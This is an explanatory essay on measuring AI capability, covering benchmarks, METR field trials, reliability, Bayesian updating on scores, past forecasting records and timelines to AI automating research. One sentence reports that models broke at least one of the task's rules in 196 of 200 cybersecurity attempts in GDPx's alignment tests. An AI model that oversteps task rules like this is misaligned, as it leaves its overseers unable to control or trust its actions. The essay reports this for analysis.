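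The tests also set different standards. A model can win on GDPval with flawed work if the professional's work was worse, but on a pass-or-fail task it has to meet a fixed standard that some professionals might miss. A human baseline would make GDPx's 12% easier to interpret. If professionals passed 40% of the same tasks in eight hours, the best model would look far stronger than if they passed 95%.

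Finally, test-makers choose different tasks. Mercor used language models to help make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and SemiAnalysis left out government, property and insurance because it expects the first large AI revenues to come from other sectors. None of the five scores is an estimate of the share of human work that AI can do.

Brand and Burnham don't think a near-perfect score on GDPval, APEX-Agents or the Remote Labor Index would mean AI could replace whole jobs. They expect people to spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it. Checking can use up much of the time saved. OpenAI found models about 100 times faster than experts on GDPval, but The Decoder points out that this figure counts only the time the model runs.

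Suppose a task takes a professional seven hours and checking a model's draft takes her one. Suppose also that 26% of drafts, the share of comparisons that GPT-5.2 Pro lost, are so poor that she has to start again. She then spends an average of 1 + 0.26 × 7 = 2.8 hours per task, so she works about two and a half times as fast as she would without the model. If checking takes four hours, she saves only about a sixth of her time.

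### What happened when people used the models

Field studies include the checking and other work that tests leave out. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most careful, which METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen programmers worked through 246 tasks on projects they already knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for, mostly a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%.

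These programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, which made them hard to help. METR's own maintainers had also fixed its code far faster than outside contractors. An assistant that works like a capable contractor may greatly help someone new to a project even if it is useless to a maintainer, so the trial doesn't show that AI slowed programmers down in general. The programmers' mistaken belief is harder to dismiss. If they could be wrong by about 40 percentage points about their own work, first impressions of a new model, good or bad, are poor evidence of how much it helps.

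METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. By its February 2026 update, AI appeared to cut task times by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, although the margin of error for each estimate included no effect. Many programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so METR thinks its estimates understate the benefit and is redesigning the experiment.

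METR also checked whether code that passes a benchmark's tests is good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 changes written by models from 2024 and 2025. After adjusting for the fact that maintainers also reject some changes written by people, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. The models could not revise their work in response to the maintainers' comments, as a human programmer can, and METR does not claim to have found a basic limit in what they can do.

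Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The first two figures are compatible if coding is only part of the work. For example, if coding took 36% of the effort behind a release, making it 2.8 times as fast without speeding up anything else would increase releases by 30%. The download figures are harder to interpret. The extra programs may not be worth having, or people may not have time for more apps, even good ones.

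Research also divides into carrying out the work and deciding what is worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Mollick had a similar experience with Fable, which was better at statistics than at judging what to leave out. Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been hard to satisfy.

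### Capability, reliability and adoption

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor separate advances in AI methods from building useful products, and both of these from the slower process by which people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. They think it is a mistake to treat all of this as one process. A laboratory can release a better model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it may have to retrain its staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible when the model is wrong.

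Electricity is their best-known comparison. Factory owners gained little at first from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors.

Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) found that reliability improved much less than accuracy across 14 models released over about 18 months. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measured reliability by whether models gave consistent results, coped with reworded requests, failed predictably and avoided serious harm when they failed.

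Two models with the same average benchmark score can differ in how much work they can take over. Suppose each succeeds 80% of the time. The first always succeeds at the same four-fifths of tasks and always fails at the rest, so a company can learn which tasks it does reliably and hand those over. The second has an 80% chance of success on every task, so it gets a given task right five times in a row only 33% of the time, and someone has to check everything it does.

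Models were especially unreliable in GDPx's alignment tests, where they broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts. A security firm could not leave such a model unsupervised, even if the model found every flaw it was looking for.

Believers in rapid progress can fairly reply to part of this argument that slow adoption is weak evidence of limited ability. OpenAI points out that the internet and smartphones took more than a decade to go from invention to widespread use. Electric motors worked well during the years when factory owners gained little from them. A law firm might not use a model because its insurer forbids it, however capable the model is. Sceptics are therefore wrong to cite weak productivity figures as proof that models have stopped improving.

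Slow adoption doesn't explain the reliability problems. The programmers in METR's first trial had already adopted the tools and wanted them to help, and the maintainers had finished code in front of them to accept or reject. On the Remote Labor Index, the model does the whole freelance project, so a manager's reluctance to use it can't explain a failure. Unreliability is also a serious shortfall from human-level performance. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous, and a system isn't highly autonomous if a person has to check everything it does.

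Fast adoption is no better evidence of ability. Many programmers in METR's second trial avoided working without AI, though the first trial had shown that programmers could feel faster while working more slowly. A company can test whether a model helps by randomly choosing which jobs use it, as METR did, and counting the hours until the work is good enough to use.

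## How far one new result should move a forecast

Randomised trials take months, so most people have to judge a new model from the benchmark scores published at its launch. How much a score should change a forecast depends on how likely that score was under each explanation.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

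The prior odds are the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities before the result, and the posterior odds are that ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that models' broad ability is rising and that their gains are specific to the tests, so her prior odds are 1 to 1. A new model then passes a well-known public test. She thinks it had an 80% chance of passing if broad ability is rising and a 60% chance if gains are specific to the tests, since developers can practise for a public test. (All percentages here are illustrative.) Multiplying her prior odds by 80/60 gives 4 to 3, so her belief that broad ability is rising goes from 50% to about 57%.

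For a hidden test in an unfamiliar format, she might put the chances at 60% and 15%. The ratio is then 4, and a pass raises her belief to 80%.

A failure on either test would have lowered her belief by nearly the same amount, to 33% for the public test (odds of 20 to 40) and 32% for the hidden one (odds of 40 to 85). A public test can therefore justify only a small change in her belief when a model passes, but a fairly large one when it fails.

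People who agree on these chances can still disagree after the result if they started with different forecasts. The pass on the hidden test would move a sceptic from 10% to 31% and a believer from 90% to 97%. Some people may also dispute the 15%. If developers could have trained on similar tasks, as they could for ARC-AGI-3, the right figure might be 40%, and a pass would move an undecided person from 50% to only 60%.

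### Why passes don't simply add up

If the model passes five public tests and the tests are independent, she multiplies the odds by 4/3 five times, which gives about 4.2 to 1, or 81%. But if the tests are so similar that any model which passes one passes them all, five passes are no more evidence than one, and her belief should stay at 57%. For each further test, she has to estimate how likely a pass was given the passes she already knew about. Second Thoughts illustrates this with a tennis player who wins all four major titles. The run is impressive, but nobody expects the player to beat cyclists in the Tour de France.

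Test-makers choose tasks that current models fail, so a low score on a new test is little reason to lower a forecast. Scores also often rise steeply afterwards. A commenter on Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) gives the example of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster should find out how fast scores usually rise on new tests, and change the forecast only if scores on this one rise faster or slower than that.

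Developers choose which scores to announce. Suppose there are 20 hidden tests like the one above, and a model whose gains are test-specific has a 15% chance of passing each. If the chances are independent, it will pass at least one of them 96% of the time (1 − 0.85^20). A model with broad ability is almost certain to pass at least one. If the company announces one pass without reporting the other 19 results, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.04, so the announcement provides almost no evidence of broad ability.

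### The record of benchmark forecasts

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. These included MMLU and MATH, a set of competition problems from his own research group on which the best score was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH by 30 June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had given scores that high very little probability. They also underestimated progress on a video test, but slightly overestimated it on a test of whether image recognition withstands deliberate interference.

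How accurate a forecast looks can depend heavily on the exact date. Google's Minerva model set the MATH record on the day the forecasts were for. If it had come out a day later, the best score on that date would still have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Steinhardt doubts that the forecasters were simply careless. He had also paid a well-regarded forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

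The next round went better for some forecasters. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his own forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did, but the contest's forecasters missed MMLU badly again. Superforecasters in a separate tournament also looked too pessimistic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

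The table adds two later sets of forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

| Forecast | Forecasters | Median | Result |
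|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Steinhardt's contest | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Steinhardt's contest | 57.1% | About 68% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 62% | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Institute's experts | 14% | At least 33% |
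| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Institute's experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |

The people in the 2025 survey were more accurate than most, but one of their larger mistakes was about which scores companies would publish. Some thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on Cybench because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, yet companies published them.

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025, the median expert expected the best score to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, but a reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems. The expert forecast for 2026 amounted to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. Earlier models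 had together solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one. On a set this small, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Todd gives a best score of 53% for the end of 2025, possibly from a different set of problems, since the benchmark changes over time.

The forecasts of time horizons became outdated even faster. In the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which ran from 20 April to 11 May, all three groups expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year to be between three and four hours. METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert also gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, which models would complete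 early in 2027 even at METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months. The experts' date therefore made sense only if they expected a sharp slowdown or distrusted the trend.

Todd says his forecasts were low partly because he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. In the logistic formula behind Epoch's index, these two steps are nearly equal, while a step from 10% to 12% is less than a third as large as the step from 2% to 4%.

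A forecaster whose predictions have been too low this often should raise the next one and widen its range. But most of the big misses involved mathematics or programming, and they probably all happened because developers found ways to train models on problems with answers a computer can check. Those misses are therefore weaker evidence that forecasts about management or medicine are also too low.

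### Whether forecasters also missed the practical effects

Forecasters underestimated AI sales and use. The median forecaster in the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of the year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters also expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

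They did better on the economy as a whole. Todd says that most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. They overestimated public concern. The forecast in the 2025 survey was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

The people in the 2025 survey were roughly right about most scores but underestimated revenue by half, so low score forecasts can't be the whole reason for low revenue forecasts. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, since the programmers in METR's first trial would probably have paid for a tool that was slowing them down. These comparisons use group medians, which don't show whether the individuals who guessed too low on scores also guessed too low on revenue.

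In mathematics, results came decades earlier than forecast. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take years. In late November, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann Hypothesis, in Lean. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten that proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Even if mathematicians find a flaw in one of these results, a median of 2054 now looks far too late.

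### Why the same evidence moved some dates and not others

Forecasts of when AI will reach human level differ partly because forecasters are predicting different events. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* about AI rapidly taking over AI research, forecasts several milestones.

| Forecast in 2026 | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
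| AI Futures Project, April | AI that a leading company would lay off all its human programmers to keep using | Mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median) |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI that can take over AI research | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The Institute's forecast is even later than its date suggests, because its experts gave an 80% chance, not certainty, that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Combining the medians gives only about a 40% chance of that agreement by 2050.

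A coding result bears directly on the April milestone in the table but much less on the Institute's definition, because a system could replace every programmer and still fall short of a good judge or diplomat. The AI Futures Project also forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, whereas the Institute's panel could allow for regulation or a pause.

A change of method can move a forecast date as much as new results do. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team now assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Three months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

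*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team's August post, forecasts full automation from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed for full automation at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date would be November 2027. If the doubling time stayed at five months but uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range he cites from a METR study, the date would be May 2029, so a single new measurement can move this forecast by a year.

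In November the team got such a measurement. METR had spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

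Zvi barely changed his forecast because, as he explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he already believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own pace. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, whereas Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Under Bayes' rule, a result that someone already expected should change their forecast very little. Zvi still puts the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 a little under 50%, which is fairly close to Lifland's forecast, even though Lifland moved much more.

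METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also has a selection problem that readers can't correct. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers can't see the hidden evidence and have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

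Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasters are relying on the wrong evidence, because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. He cites data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google, where models complete much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. He says the length of task that models could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail. METR's report covers only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they studied.

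They could also be describing different kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, models will succeed half the time on some software projects that would take a person years or even decades. The prediction covers only projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas, and at a 90% success rate the post expects a horizon of hours or days. A forecaster who accepts this could bring forward her date for automated coding by years and leave her date for the Institute's kind of AGI almost unchanged. She will know by the end of 2027 whether the AI Futures Project was right about AI research, but testing a median forecast of 2050 will take much longer.
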